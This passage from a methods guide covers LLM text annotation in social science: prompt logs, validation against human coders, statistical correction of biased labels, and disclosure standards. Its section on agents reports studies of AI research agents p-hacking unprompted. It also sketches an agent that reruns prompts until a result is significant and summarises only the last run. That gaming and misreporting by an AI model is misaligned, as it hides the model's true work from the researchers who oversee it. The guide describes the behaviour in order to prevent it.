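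The team can now develop the prompt, fix it and run it in five steps.

1. Divide the hand-coded posts before writing anything. McLaren and colleagues recommend taking examples from one part, comparing prompts on another and using a third only once, to report the final accuracy. Suppose the team tries 20 prompts on 200 posts, and every prompt is really 90% accurate. If their errors are independent, the best one will score about 94% by luck, and only fresh posts will reveal this. A team can avoid most of the problem by giving the model the human coders' codebook unchanged.
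2. Remove the party column from the development data. The team can then tune the prompt for accuracy but can't tune it for β, even unconsciously.
3. Register either one configuration or a set. Thomas and colleagues' template covers the exact prompts and settings, the number of texts per request, the statistical test and what counts as a valid answer. It also asks for a rule on invalid answers, such as one retry and then exclusion. The incivility team should send refusals to human coders instead.
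4. Run every registered configuration and report every β, including those that spoil the story.
5. Keep a log of every prompt from the first draft on, with the reason for each decision.

A log needs only a line per attempt. This one has invented results:

| Prompt | Change | Accuracy on 200 development posts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Codebook definition only | 86% | Replace |
| P2 | P1 plus indicators and the boundary case | 91% | Keep |
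| P3 | P2 plus ten examples | 90% | Drop, no gain |
| P4 | P2 with ten posts per request | 87%, three labels missing | Drop |

Baumann and colleagues likewise advise authors to document every combination of model and prompt they tested, and reviewers to be suspicious of a single configuration reported without justification. The authors' log could leave out some tests, but a reader can compare it with the dates and number of requests on the provider's bill. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* is a good example of openness, since its authors deposited all their prompts, raw outputs, parsed results and code.

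Suppose the team registers four paraphrases of P2 and three models, giving twelve configurations. The values of β range from 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points, with a median of 1.9, and eight are significant. β is positive in every configuration, but its size varies widely. The count of eight out of twelve isn't a statistical test, because the configurations share posts and errors. The range isn't a confidence interval either, because the team chose the configurations. Thomas and colleagues object that hand-picked robustness checks put no limit on the error in configurations nobody ran. Registering the set in advance prevents the team from picking only the checks that agree, but it doesn't make the labels correct.

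The team should also report how often the prompts agree on individual posts. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) calls this inter-prompt reliability and measures it as the agreement between each pair of equivalent prompts. Raw agreement overstates reliability when a category is rare, because prompts often agree by chance. Two prompts that each labelled a random 10% of posts "uncivil" would still agree on 82% of posts. Correcting for chance agreement therefore helps, as does reporting the figure separately for each party.

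Running many configurations multiplies the number of requests. Camuffo and colleagues' protocol sets separate budgets for the number of prompts, repeated samples and models. Four prompts, three samples and three models mean 36 requests per post, or 360,000 for the whole study. If that is too many, the team can label all the posts with its main configuration and run the others on a random subset, though β will be less precise for each of those configurations.

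### Conversations and agents

Some studies have no single prompt to register or report. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend combining their script with a rolling window, in which each request includes labels the model gave to earlier texts, to reduce the influence of any one phrasing. But the full prompt for post 5,000 then depends on the order of the posts and on the model's previous answers, and an early mistake can affect later labels. The team has to save every request exactly as the script sent it, in order, because a published template isn't enough to check such a study.

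In a long conversation, each message from the user responds to the model's last answer. A researcher can resend a fixed list of messages, but the later ones may stop making sense once the model answers differently. If a second LLM plays the user, its prompt, version and settings are also part of the configuration, and others can rerun the two models together and compare the distribution of outcomes. If a person held the conversation, no rerun will follow the same course, and an auditor has to work from the transcript.

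An agent is an LLM that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a code interpreter, and it writes many of its own prompts. It can also p-hack, and Thomas and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems for conducting research did so frequently, without human direction.

Suppose the incivility team tells an agent to find out whether party A is less civil than party B. The agent writes a prompt, labels the posts and gets an insignificant β. It then rewrites the prompt five times and reports the sixth result. The agent has tried six configurations in response to one instruction, but its closing summary may mention only the last. The other five would then appear only in the full transcript, which should include the initial instruction, every request and answer, every tool call with its result, and the code and files the agent later discarded. Few people will read thousands of steps,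 but a short script can list each prompt the agent wrote and each regression it ran.

Hiding the party column works for agents as well as people. An agent can write and test the prompt without access to the party data, and a fixed script can then run the registered configurations and the regression. If the agent has to do the whole analysis, the team should register the instruction and the number of runs, and report every run, because reporting only the best of ten is also p-hacking.

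## Checking labels against human coders and correcting estimates

Running twelve configurations shows how much β depends on the team's choices, but all twelve estimates may be wrong in the same direction. To find out, the team needs labels made without an LLM.

Suppose trained coders label a random 500 of the 10,000 posts without seeing the model's labels. If they disagree with the model on 10% of the 500, the model's error rate on all 10,000 posts is probably between about 7% and 13%. This estimate holds whatever caused the errors, because a random sample tends to include errors from a filter, a hidden system prompt or a quirk of the training data in proportion to how common they are. Validation can therefore make up for much of what the team doesn't know about a closed model. The team can estimate how often the labels are wrong, and for which party, even if it never learns why.

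### Why accuracy is not enough

In the following example, each party wrote 5,000 posts, and the parties are equally uncivil.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncivil posts | 500 (10%) | 500 (10%) |
| Uncivil posts that the model labels "civil" | 50 | 200 |
| Civil posts that the model labels "uncivil" | 225 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Posts that the model labels "uncivil" | 675 (13.5%) | 345 (6.9%) |

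The model is about 95% accurate for both parties, yet β is 6.6 percentage points instead of zero. Accuracy depends on the sum of the two kinds of error, but the measured share of uncivil posts depends on the difference between them. False alarms outnumber misses for party A, which raises its measured share by 3.5 points, while misses outnumber false alarms for party B, which lowers party B's by 3.1 points.

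Errors unrelated to party also distort β. If the model misses 20% of uncivil posts and wrongly flags 5% of civil ones in both parties, a true gap of four points between the parties shrinks to three.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficient only 40% of the time. A majority vote of several models may reduce labeling errors, but Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, point out that this doesn't justify treating the combined label as error-free.

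The same problem appears with real data. In one of Baumann and colleagues' tasks, some labels had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion for half the hypotheses. For several models and tasks, LLM labels led to wrong conclusions more often than labels with the same F1 score and purely random errors, which suggests that the LLMs' errors were systematic. High agreement among human coders isn't reassuring either, because it did not correlate significantly with the risk of a wrong conclusion.

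### A party difference with the wrong sign

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested LLM labels of incivility on nearly 2,900 tweets by members of Congress, which Ballard and colleagues had collected for an earlier study. All ten sets of LLM labels made Republicans look more uncivil than Democrats, while the gold labels showed the opposite. Labels from Mistral, prompted with examples, overestimated the coefficient by 23 percentage points.

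These labels were far less accurate than those in the example above. The best of the ten combinations missed 47% of the uncivil tweets and mislabelled 16% of the civil ones. The worst, GPT-5.5-mini without examples, mislabelled 48% of all tweets, and its errors were related to party. Even a small validation sample would have revealed the low accuracy, but a researcher would have had to break the errors down by party to see whether they biased the coefficient up or down.

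Timoneda and Vallejo Vera repeated the test on two other datasets. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, the encoder model they recommend, on the hand-coded texts.

| Texts and label | Predictor | Coefficient from LLM labels | Coefficient from RoBERTa labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets: uncivil or not | Party | Wrong sign in all ten cases | Close to gold |
| Articles: political threat or not | Year | Close to gold with the best model; too high with some others, too low with one | Slightly too high |
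| Campaign ads: negative or not | Incumbency | Close to gold with the best models, too high with others | Close to gold |

The models did relatively well on the campaign ads, and their coefficients were most consistent there. For the articles, GPT-5.5 with examples in the prompt came closer to the gold coefficient than RoBERTa did. A researcher without gold labels couldn't have known which of the three situations applied. The direction of the errors can also differ between models, so *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that switching models mid-project may reverse the conclusion.

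### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers can use the gold labels to correct β as well as to check the model. Egami and colleagues call their method design-based supervised learning (DSL). In its simplest form, it replaces each post's label with

corrected value = model's label + (R / p) × (gold label − model's label)

R is 1 if the coders labelled the post and 0 if they didn't, and p is the chance that the post is selected for hand-coding. If the team hand-codes a random 500 of 10,000 posts, p is 0.05 and 1/p is 20. Each hand-coded post then represents 20 posts, so the formula multiplies each error the coders find by 20.

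If the model labels a civil post "uncivil", the post's model label is 1 and its gold label is 0. Its corrected value stays at 1 if the coders don't select it and becomes 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19 if they do. The probability that they select it is 5%, so its average corrected value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0, which is the gold label.

The same holds for every post. R equals 1 with probability p, so R/p averages 1 over all the samples the team might have drawn. The average corrected value is therefore

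model's label + (gold label − model's label) = gold label

The model's label cancels out, so the proof requires no assumptions about the model, its prompt or its filters. It does require random selection once the team has set p. A post the model refused to label can get an arbitrary placeholder label, as long as the post could be selected for human coding.

Suppose the model labels 3,000 of the 10,000 posts "uncivil", or 30%. Among the 500 hand-coded posts, the coders find 50 false alarms and 10 misses, so they count 40 fewer uncivil posts than the model does, or 8% of the sample. Subtracting 8 percentage points from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 22%.

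To correct β, the team regresses the corrected values on party, which corrects each party's share separately. In the example with 95% accuracy, the average correction would be −3.5 points for party A and +3.1 for party B, leaving both at the true 10%. The method corrects averages but not individual posts. A value of −19 isn't a meaningful measure of a single tweet, so the team can't use it to identify the least civil politician's worst post.

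The full method replaces the LLM's label in the formula with a prediction of the gold label. A small statistical model, trained on the hand-coded posts, makes this prediction from the LLM's label and other useful information, such as the post's length. Egami and colleagues divide the data into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no post's gold label influences its own prediction. For the same reason, the team should not reuse the posts on which it developed its prompt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software packages, including dsl for R and ppi_py for Python. The Python package implements prediction-powered inference, a closely related method.

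Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 18 datasets. In one, an LLM detected misinformation with 78% accuracy. Estimates from its uncorrected labels missed the true share of misinformation by nine points, and their 95% intervals contained the true share in fewer than 1% of trials. With 100 gold labels, DSL removed the bias, and its intervals contained the true share 96% of the time. DSL also corrected the sign of the estimates in Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's incivility data and brought them within about two points of the gold coefficient.

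### What breaks the correction

The team must know each post's chance of selection, and that chance must be above zero. A convenience sample breaks this rule. If the coders pick the 500 posts that are easiest to judge, the model may have labelled all of them correctly. The correction is then zero, and the estimate stays at 30% instead of falling to 22%. Coding only the most recent posts can fail too, because the model may make different mistakes on older ones.

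The team can give posts different chances of being selected for human coding. It could select 20% of the posts on which its models disagree and 2% of those on which they agree. An error found in the first group would then count five times and an error found in the second 50 times. But the team can't skip the posts on which the models agree, because the models may all be wrong about them.

### The price in precision

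The table below continues the example in which accuracy is 95% and the parties are equally uncivil. The coders label 250 random posts from each party, and the standard errors come from the simple version of DSL.

| Analysis | Average β (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| LLM labels for all 10,000 posts, uncorrected | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| 500 hand-coded posts alone | 0 | 2.7 |
| LLM labels corrected with the 500 hand-coded posts | 0 | 2.1 |
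| All 10,000 posts hand-coded | 0 | 0.6 |

The uncorrected estimate is precise but biased. Correcting it removes the bias and more than triples the standard error, so a gap would have to exceed four points to be significant. The LLM labels are still useful, since without them the team would have to hand-code about 850 posts to get the same precision. To bring the standard error down to one point, the team would have to hand-code about 2,400 posts, nearly a quarter of the total.

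LLM labels can also make the estimate less precise than one based on the hand-coded posts alone. In the simple version of DSL, this happens when the difference between the gold and LLM labels varies more than the gold labels do. If s is the share of uncivil posts, the gold labels have a variance of s(1 − s), or 0.09 when 10% of posts are uncivil. The variance of the difference is roughly the model's error rate, so in this example the LLM labels reduce precision if the model mislabels more than about 9% of posts. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that researchers can check a similar break-even condition on the validation sample before labelling the rest of the texts.

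When 10% of the tweets in their incivility data had gold labels, those tweets alone gave a 95% interval 25 percentage points wide. Correcting the LLM labels widened the interval to 30 points with the best model and prompt, and to 46 with the worst. The full set of gold labels gave an interval about 8 points wide.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose a stacked ensemble to recover some of the lost precision. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the gold label from the labels of three open-weight models (Gemma, Llama and Mistral). The regression gives more weight to the more informative models and returns a probability for each text, which DSL then corrects. The resulting intervals were narrower than those from DSL on the best single model, by 23% when 10% of the tweets had gold labels, 24% when 20% did and 15% when 50% did.

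The ensemble also saves researchers from guessing which model will work best. However, its intervals were about as wide as those from the hand-coded tweets alone, so the LLM labels added almost no precision on this dataset. The improvement over the best single model was smaller on the other two datasets.

Researchers can also gain precision in other ways. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping an LLM's full probabilities, rather than only its most likely label, can matter, which is another reason to store the probabilities from an open-weight model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also recommend correcting RoBERTa's labels when there are many texts and enough hand-coded ones to train it. In their tests, the average LLM needed gold labels for 18.8% of the texts to match the precision RoBERTa reached with 10%. But they trained RoBERTa on about 90% of each dataset's gold labels, so a researcher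 with gold labels for only 10% of the texts should expect RoBERTa's advantage to be smaller.

### Are the LLM labels worth using at all?

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies for wrong conclusions. Each remedy combined a way of selecting texts for human coding with a way of using the human labels. Researchers could analyze the human labels alone, substitute them for the LLM's labels on the same texts, or use them in a correction such as DSL. Remedies that used an LLM also differed in their method for choosing the model.

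The remedies' results depended heavily on how they used the human labels and only slightly on how they selected texts. The false-positive rate was around 10% with 100 human labels and no LLM labels, but 30% to 38% when human and LLM labels were mixed without a correction. Baumann and colleagues conclude that 100 human labels control false positives better than 100,000 LLM labels.

This comparison favors the small sample, because 100 labels rarely produce a significant result, whether or not there is a real difference. If 10% of one party's posts and 20% of the other's are uncivil, a sample of 50 posts from each will miss the difference about 70% of the time. Even random labels produced few false positives in the same study.

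The corrections greatly reduced false positives but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mix. The uncorrected analysis treats every LLM label as certain, so its intervals are too narrow and it finds more effects, both real and spurious. Overall, using 1,000 human labels alone worked best, with a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time. Using the human labels to choose the best LLM for the task lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by only about four points compared with always using GPT-4o.

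Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, which compared DSL and prediction-powered inference with expert labels alone on four datasets. On average, both methods came closer than expert labels alone to the coefficients from a fully hand-coded dataset, and DSL came closest. But on a misinformation dataset, DSL did worse than expert labels alone, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Both methods also became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

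Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured the distance between coefficients, while Baumann and colleagues counted conclusions about significance, which can flip after a tiny change in a coefficient. The studies also used different tasks and models, which matters because, as the break-even condition shows, LLM labels improve precision on some tasks and reduce it on others. The incivility team can therefore register a rule in advance, such as using the corrected LLM labels only if they pass the break-even test on the validation sample. Choosing between the two estimates after seeing both values of β would be another form of p-hacking.

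### When coders disagree

DSL moves the estimate towards the gold labels, so it also passes on their errors. If the coders are more forgiving of party A's insults, the correction will build their bias into β. The team can reduce this risk by hiding the author's name and party from the coders. Random errors are common too. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite an audit of ten widely used benchmark datasets, in which at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. Baumann and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping texts on which the coders disagreed, so their results provide little evidence about ambiguous texts.

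Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, apply the correction twice. Two coders label a random sample, and an expert reviews a random part of it. The expert can review a larger share of the posts on which the coders disagree, but every other post in the sample must also have some chance of being reviewed. The method uses the expert's labels to correct the coders' labels, and uses the corrected labels to correct the LLM's. In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, as long as the coders' labels contained useful information.

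This still makes the expert's judgment the standard. A text may have no single correct label for incivility, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a growing body of research that rejects the idea that every text has one. The team can only claim that β measures incivility as its codebook defines it and its expert applies it. Publishing the codebook and the individual coders' labels lets readers who define incivility differently check how much the difference matters.

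### When there are no gold labels

At a minute per post, two coders would need 80 hours in total to produce gold labels for the 2,400 posts in the example above. Egami and Shin offer a method that uses three or more imperfect sets of labels instead. With three models, each post gets one of eight patterns of labels. The shares of the patterns add up to 100%, so only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the true share of uncivil posts and, for each model, the rates at which it flags uncivil posts and civil ones. The team can therefore solve for the true share, provided each model does better than chance.

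The calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent among posts with the same true label and similar observed features, such as length or topic. LLMs often make the same mistakes, which violates this assumption. If all three models mislabel sarcasm as incivility, the method may treat their agreement as evidence that the sarcastic posts are uncivil. With only three models, the assumption can't be tested. A fourth model allows some checks, but passing them doesn't prove that the errors are independent. Egami and Shin suggest using models from different families and adding human coders, even inexpert ones, because people tend to make different mistakes from LLMs. If the assumption is in serious doubt, they recommend collecting at least a few gold labels.

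Gold labels don't exist for some outputs. For example, if a simulated survey respondent doesn't correspond to a real person, there is no true answer to compare with the simulated one. Researchers can compare the distribution of simulated answers with a real survey's, but a match on old questions doesn't guarantee a match on new ones. If each simulated respondent stands for an identifiable person, researchers can interview a random sample of those people and treat their answers as gold labels.

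Open-ended text, such as a summary of an interview, has no single correct version, but coders can still judge specific properties of it, such as whether it contains a claim that the interview doesn't support. If coders judge a random sample of summaries, researchers can estimate how often such claims occur, though this works only for faults that someone has defined.

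## Disclosure standards and how to fill them in

Readers can weigh a validation result only if the paper reports it, along with the model, prompt and settings that produced the labels. Several groups of researchers have written checklists of what to report. The checklists all include basics such as the model's version, but they differ on how much authors should say about discarded prompts and about parts of the system that the provider keeps secret.

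### How GUIDE-LLM came about

GUIDE-LLM, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in June 2026, covers behavioral and social science. MCML's *How Should Researchers Report Their Use of LLMs?* (2026) stresses that GUIDE-LLM sets a minimum standard for transparency and doesn't tell researchers how to use LLMs.

Feuerriegel and colleagues developed the standard with a Delphi study, which looks for agreement among experts through repeated surveys. A core team of ten drafted 29 possible items. In the first round, 68 experts rated each one from −2 ("strongly exclude") to +2 ("strongly include"). The team then dropped the only item with a negative average, on environmental impact, and merged several others. In the second round, 80 experts voted on the remaining 22. Fourteen received the more than two-thirds of votes needed for inclusion, and the other eight became optional.

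| Part of the checklist | Items, with the share of experts who voted to include them |
|---|---|
| Scope | What the LLM did (98%); how closely people supervised it (74%) |
| Model and system | Exact model, version and access date (100%); access mode, and whether requests were separate (85%); settings and number of runs (94%); customization, such as fine-tuning or web search (84%); memory across sessions (79%) |
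| Prompts | Exact prompts (99%); system-wide instructions (88%) |
| Data | Handling of personal or sensitive data (75%) |
| Validation | Human checks of the output (85%); post-processing (78%) |
| Reproducibility | Shared code for the LLM calls (85%) |
| Competing interests | Funding, free computing or other ties to companies (73%) |
| Optional | Conversation transcripts (66%); possible bias in the model (60%); leakage of test material into training data (56%); ethical implications (56%); computing resources (55%); reasons for choosing the model (54%); comparison with other models or methods (49%); reasons for the prompt's design (36%) |

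Transcripts missed the threshold by one vote. Several experts told the team informally that they had voted against items that didn't apply to every study, even when they considered them important. Leaving such items out is reasonable for a minimum standard, but it means that an incivility paper can complete all fourteen core items without explaining why it used a closed model or mentioning that the model may have been trained on the posts. If a paper's claim depends on either point, the paper should report it even though the item is optional.

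The checklist also depends on who took part. Of the 80 experts, 68 were in North America or Europe, and participants were offered co-authorship. None of the suggested new items made it into the checklist, so it largely covers what the core team thought of at the start.

The first draft of *GUIDE-LLM* had a separate item for provider filters. About half of the experts with an opinion wanted to keep it, and 13% were indifferent, the highest share for any item. The team merged it into the item on customization, where the template now lists "safety mechanisms" as an example of "other adaptations". An author who changed nothing about the model could easily skip that item and leave the provider's filters unreported.

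The item on system-wide instructions has a similar gap. The template says that these instructions are often not directly visible but that researchers can access them through the API. However, researchers can access only their own instructions this way, not any that the provider adds.

### Standards for other fields and designs

TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist for medical research that extends an older family of checklists for clinical prediction models. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that it covers the patient population, the model's intended place in patients' care and its performance on clinical tasks. Much of this is irrelevant to a study of politicians' posts. Researchers enter their study's design and research task in TRIPOD-LLM's online form, which then selects the items that apply.

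Other standards cover systems more complex than a single model and prompt. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) is for pipelines, which might retrieve documents, call tools or feed the answer to one prompt into the next. A second LLM often judges the results. The card's ten fields include a snapshot of the documents searched, the judge's prompt and version, and the intermediate traces (logs of each step). If the incivility team let its model look up the background to each post, for example, nobody could reproduce the labels without the same collection of documents. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) sorts studies into types and sets out eight guidelines for designing and reporting them.

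*TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for public administration researchers, divides a study's use of a language model into tasks. For each task, researchers describe the input, what the model does with it, the structure of the output and how they processed it. Leaving this out can hide how often the model failed to follow the requested format.

Political scientists have paid more attention to configurations that authors tried and abandoned. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's table of what to disclose includes a summary of the prompt variants tested and the number of repeated runs. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) recommends reporting the models, dates, settings and prompts in the main text if possible, and using the supplement to summarize the other models and prompts explored. GUIDE-LLM has no separate item for abandoned configurations, but according to the explanation of its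 prompt item, authors should describe how they refined their prompts and whether they did so after seeing interim outputs.

Coqueret and colleagues propose a reporting standard for economics articles and their replication packages, with guidance for the data editors who check the packages. They treat LLM outputs as draws from a distribution, which makes a package with the labels from only one of five runs incomplete, even if the article's main table uses only that run.

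Most of these standards cover what the researchers did. Michaelov and colleagues also ask whether the model can support the claim. If a paper makes general claims about a model, their second question is whether the system is clearly identified, known to be stable and available for others to test. A model behind an API generally doesn't meet these conditions, however well it is described, and the researchers then have to give a strong justification. The third question is whether the paper gives enough information about the model for its particular claim.

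In *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research*, Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues (2025) likewise require authors to justify using a model that may change or that others can't access. Repeating the key findings with a stable model is optional. They also require the shared code to run without errors and produce results consistent with the article, which is much stricter than only requiring authors to share code.

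The table compares four of the standards on the points that matter most for the incivility study.

| What to report | GUIDE-LLM | ReproEvalCard | Timoneda and Vallejo Vera | Michaelov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version and access date | Name and version | Name, version, repository and access date | Enough for a reader to use an identical system |
| Provider's hidden layers | Partly, under system instructions, memory and customization | No field | External services and API settings only | Whether the provider guarantees that the whole system is stable |
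| Prompts tried | In the explanation of the prompt item | No field | Summary of variants | No question |
| Repeated runs | Number | Number, seeds and sampling strategy | Number | No question |
| Validation | Whether and how people checked the output | Metrics, scoring and the judge's configuration | Not in the table, but the chapter asks authors to share validation data | No separate question |
| Raw outputs | Transcripts optional | Intermediate traces | Whether outputs are available | No question |
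| Training data | Leakage optional | No field | Only data the researchers added | If the claim depends on it |

All four cover the model's version but are much weaker on provider layers and training data. A social scientist can use GUIDE-LLM as the base and add a summary of every prompt and model tried, the raw answers, and a statement about each provider layer.

### What to write when nobody knows

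Under the instructions on GUIDE-LLM's website, authors write "N/A" for any item that doesn't apply. But the provider's system prompt applies to a study that uses a closed model, even if the authors can't see it. If they write "N/A" or "none", or leave the field blank, a reader may conclude the model received no hidden instructions.

Authors can avoid this by using four different answers.

| Answer | Meaning | Example from the incivility study |
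|---|---|---|
| None | The researchers know that there was none | Our own system prompt: none |
| Not applicable | The question doesn't arise | Fine-tuning data: not applicable, since we did not fine-tune the model |
| Not recorded | The researchers could have saved this but didn't | Model name returned by the API: not recorded |
| Not disclosed by the provider | The researchers looked for this and couldn't find it | Provider's system prompt: not disclosed by the provider (documentation checked on March 3, 2026) |

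"Not recorded" means the researchers failed to note a detail, while "not disclosed by the provider" means they had no way to know it. The date on the second answer matters because providers edit their documentation and may publish the information later. A date also lets reviewers check whether the information was public at the time, so the answer is harder to use as an excuse.

Authors should report a setting even when they left it at the default. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) lists the temperature of every model it used. For two of them it gives "provider default", because claude-sonnet-5 rejects the parameter and GPT-5 did not accept it through the interface used. A blank cell would have left readers wondering whether the authors forgot to report it. If the provider doesn't publish the default value, authors should say so.

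### A complete disclosure for the incivility study

Suppose a paper's only description of its labelling is "We used ChatGPT to label the posts." The table shows what a full disclosure could contain. It follows GUIDE-LLM's items, with some additions at the end. All names and numbers in the example are invented.

| Item | Full disclosure | What "we used ChatGPT" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Labelled 10,000 posts as civil or uncivil. We used no LLM for the regression. | Whether ChatGPT also chose the categories or wrote the analysis code |
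| Automation | A script stored the labels without human review, except for refusals (see post-processing). | Whether anyone read the labels |
| Model | Provider X, x-large-2026-01-15, on March 3 and 4, 2026. The API returned this name with every answer. Size: not disclosed by the provider. | Which of many models produced the labels, and when |
| Access | Provider X's own API, one post per request. | Whether the team used the API or the chat interface, and whether earlier posts could influence later labels |
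| Settings | Temperature: the API rejects this setting; default value not disclosed by the provider. Reasoning effort: low. Limit: 500 output tokens. Five runs, combined by majority vote. | How much the labels vary between runs |
| Customization | No fine-tuning, tools, web search or fallback model. Provider's filters: rules not disclosed by the provider. | Whether the model could look up the posts or their authors |
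| Memory | None. | Whether earlier chats about the hypothesis affected the labels |
| Prompts | Full text in Appendix A. We tested four drafts on 200 separate posts, without the party column. The log is in Appendix B. | How the team defined incivility, and how many prompts it tried |
| System prompt | Ours: none. Provider's: not disclosed by the provider (documentation checked on March 3, 2026). | Whether the model had other instructions |
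| Data | Public posts. We removed the author's name and party from each request. | Whether the model could use the author's party as a clue |
| Validation | Two coders, blind to party and to the model's labels, coded 250 random posts per party. The model made 17 errors for party A (10 false alarms, 7 misses) and 13 for party B (7 false alarms, 6 misses). | Whether the labels are accurate, and whether the errors favor one party |
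| Post-processing | We resent malformed answers once. The model refused 62 posts in every run (45 from party A, 17 from party B), and the coders labelled these. | Whether refusals became "civil" or disappeared |
| Code | Scripts, parser and README in a repository with a permanent identifier. | Nearly everything about how an answer became a 0 or a 1 |
| Competing interests | Provider X gave one author $2,000 in API credits. | Whether the authors had a reason to favor the model |
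| Model choice (optional) | The best open-weight model we could run mislabelled 11% of the validation posts, compared with 6% for this model. | Whether the team considered another model |
| Leakage (optional) | Training data: not disclosed by the provider. The posts were online before the run, but our gold labels were not. | Whether the model had already seen the answers |
| Robustness (added) | In twelve registered configurations, β ranged from 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. We report all twelve. | Whether another reasonable prompt or model changes the result |
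| Raw outputs (added) | Every answer from all five runs, with its time, stop reason and token count. | What the model actually returned |
| Estimate (added) | β is 2.0 points from the majority labels, with a standard deviation of 0.21 across runs. After correction with the gold labels, β is 1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.2. | Whether β would survive a correction for labelling errors |

The last row undermines the paper's main result. The labels are stable and 94% accurate, and β is positive in every configuration, but the corrected β is smaller than its standard error, so the team can't conclude that party A was less civil. A paper with the one-sentence description could have reported a significant two-point difference, and reviewers would have had no grounds to question it.

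Some recent papers do parts of this well. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) lists the model name it requested next to the version the API returned. Its requests for "gpt-4o", for example, went to the version from August 6, 2024. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) archives all its raw API responses, and its analysis scripts read from those files, so the analysis gives the same result every time.

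*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) explains that, because hosted models change, readers should use the stored measurements to reproduce the paper's numbers, and the code and protocol to repeat the study on new models. The paper also discloses two kinds of LLM use separately, which a general statement that "AI tools assisted with this paper" would not do. An appendix documents the models it studied and those it used as graders, and a separate statement covers the coding assistant that helped with the software, analysis and writing.

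The full table belongs in the supplement. The methods section could say: "We labelled the posts five times with x-large-2026-01-15 through Provider X's API on March 3 and 4, 2026, using the prompt in Appendix A. The model mislabelled 30 of 500 hand-coded posts. Provider X does not disclose its system prompt or filter rules. Appendix C contains the completed GUIDE-LLM checklist."

### How much papers report

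Most papers disclose far less than this. In the table, the radiology figures come from *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, the software engineering figures from *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) and *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025), the pipeline figures from Pattnayak and Bhatia, and the medical chatbot figures from *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*.

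| Papers examined | What they reported |
|---|---|
| 246 radiology studies | Exact version: 28%. Access date: 36%. Full prompts: 41%. No prompts at all: 26%. |
| Software engineering papers that use prompts | Exact version: 16%. Any mention of refining the prompts: 47%. Prompts as a threat to validity: 23%. |
| 177 LLM papers at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference | Settings: missing from almost half. |
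| 55 papers on LLM pipelines, 2022 to 2025 | Randomness controls, such as seeds or the number of runs: missing from 75%. Intermediate traces: missing from 61%. |
| 8 studies of chatbots for cancer patients and caregivers | Full prompts: none. System prompt: one. |

The percentages of papers that report a model version depend on what counts as a version. The 16% for software engineering includes only papers that name a dated snapshot, so a paper that lists only "gpt-3.5" doesn't count. This is the right test for reproduction. The 47% is harder to interpret, because some of the remaining authors may have used their first prompt unchanged, and readers can't distinguish them from authors who tried fifty prompts.

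Vague model names also cause problems for later research. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined more than 12,000 papers to measure how far the models they tested lagged behind the best available. When a paper named only "ChatGPT", the audit had to assume it meant GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. Some of those papers probably used a newer model, but they don't give enough information to check. The audit also found that papers from 2025 and 2026 report much more often whether they used a model's reasoning mode, a setting that first appeared in late 2024.

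Pattnayak and Bhatia also tried to reconstruct the setups of 20 papers from the text and appendices alone, and report that they succeeded with two. Even two seems too many, because they required a full specification of the model, prompts and decoding settings, and by their own breakdown none of the 20 papers fully specified any of these. But they ignored code repositories, where many authors keep their prompts, so the test doesn't show that the information is lost.

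A repository helps only if readers can reach it. Nine of the ICSE papers contained expired links. Only 33 of the 177 (19%) had badges from the conference's artifact evaluation, compared with 41% of the conference's other papers. In this evaluation, reviewers assess the code and data that authors choose to submit.

### What journals and conferences require

In 2026, few journals or conferences have specific rules for using LLMs as research instruments. In March, Michaelov and colleagues knew of only one policy on the study of closed models. ACL Rolling Review, a shared peer-review system for computational linguistics conferences, advises reviewers not to ask authors for comparisons with closed models. This policy protects authors who avoid closed models but requires nothing of those who use them.

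GUIDE-LLM is voluntary. Its website recommends submitting the completed checklist as supplementary material, but says that reporting every item isn't "a prescriptive requirement". Some machine learning conferences have their own submission checklists, and Feuerriegel and colleagues drew on the one from NeurIPS when drafting GUIDE-LLM. General rules on data and code, such as DA-RT in political science and replication packages in economics, also apply to LLM studies. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe the standards at top journals as a minimum and say that the reporting gap remains despite them, especially for LLM-based work.

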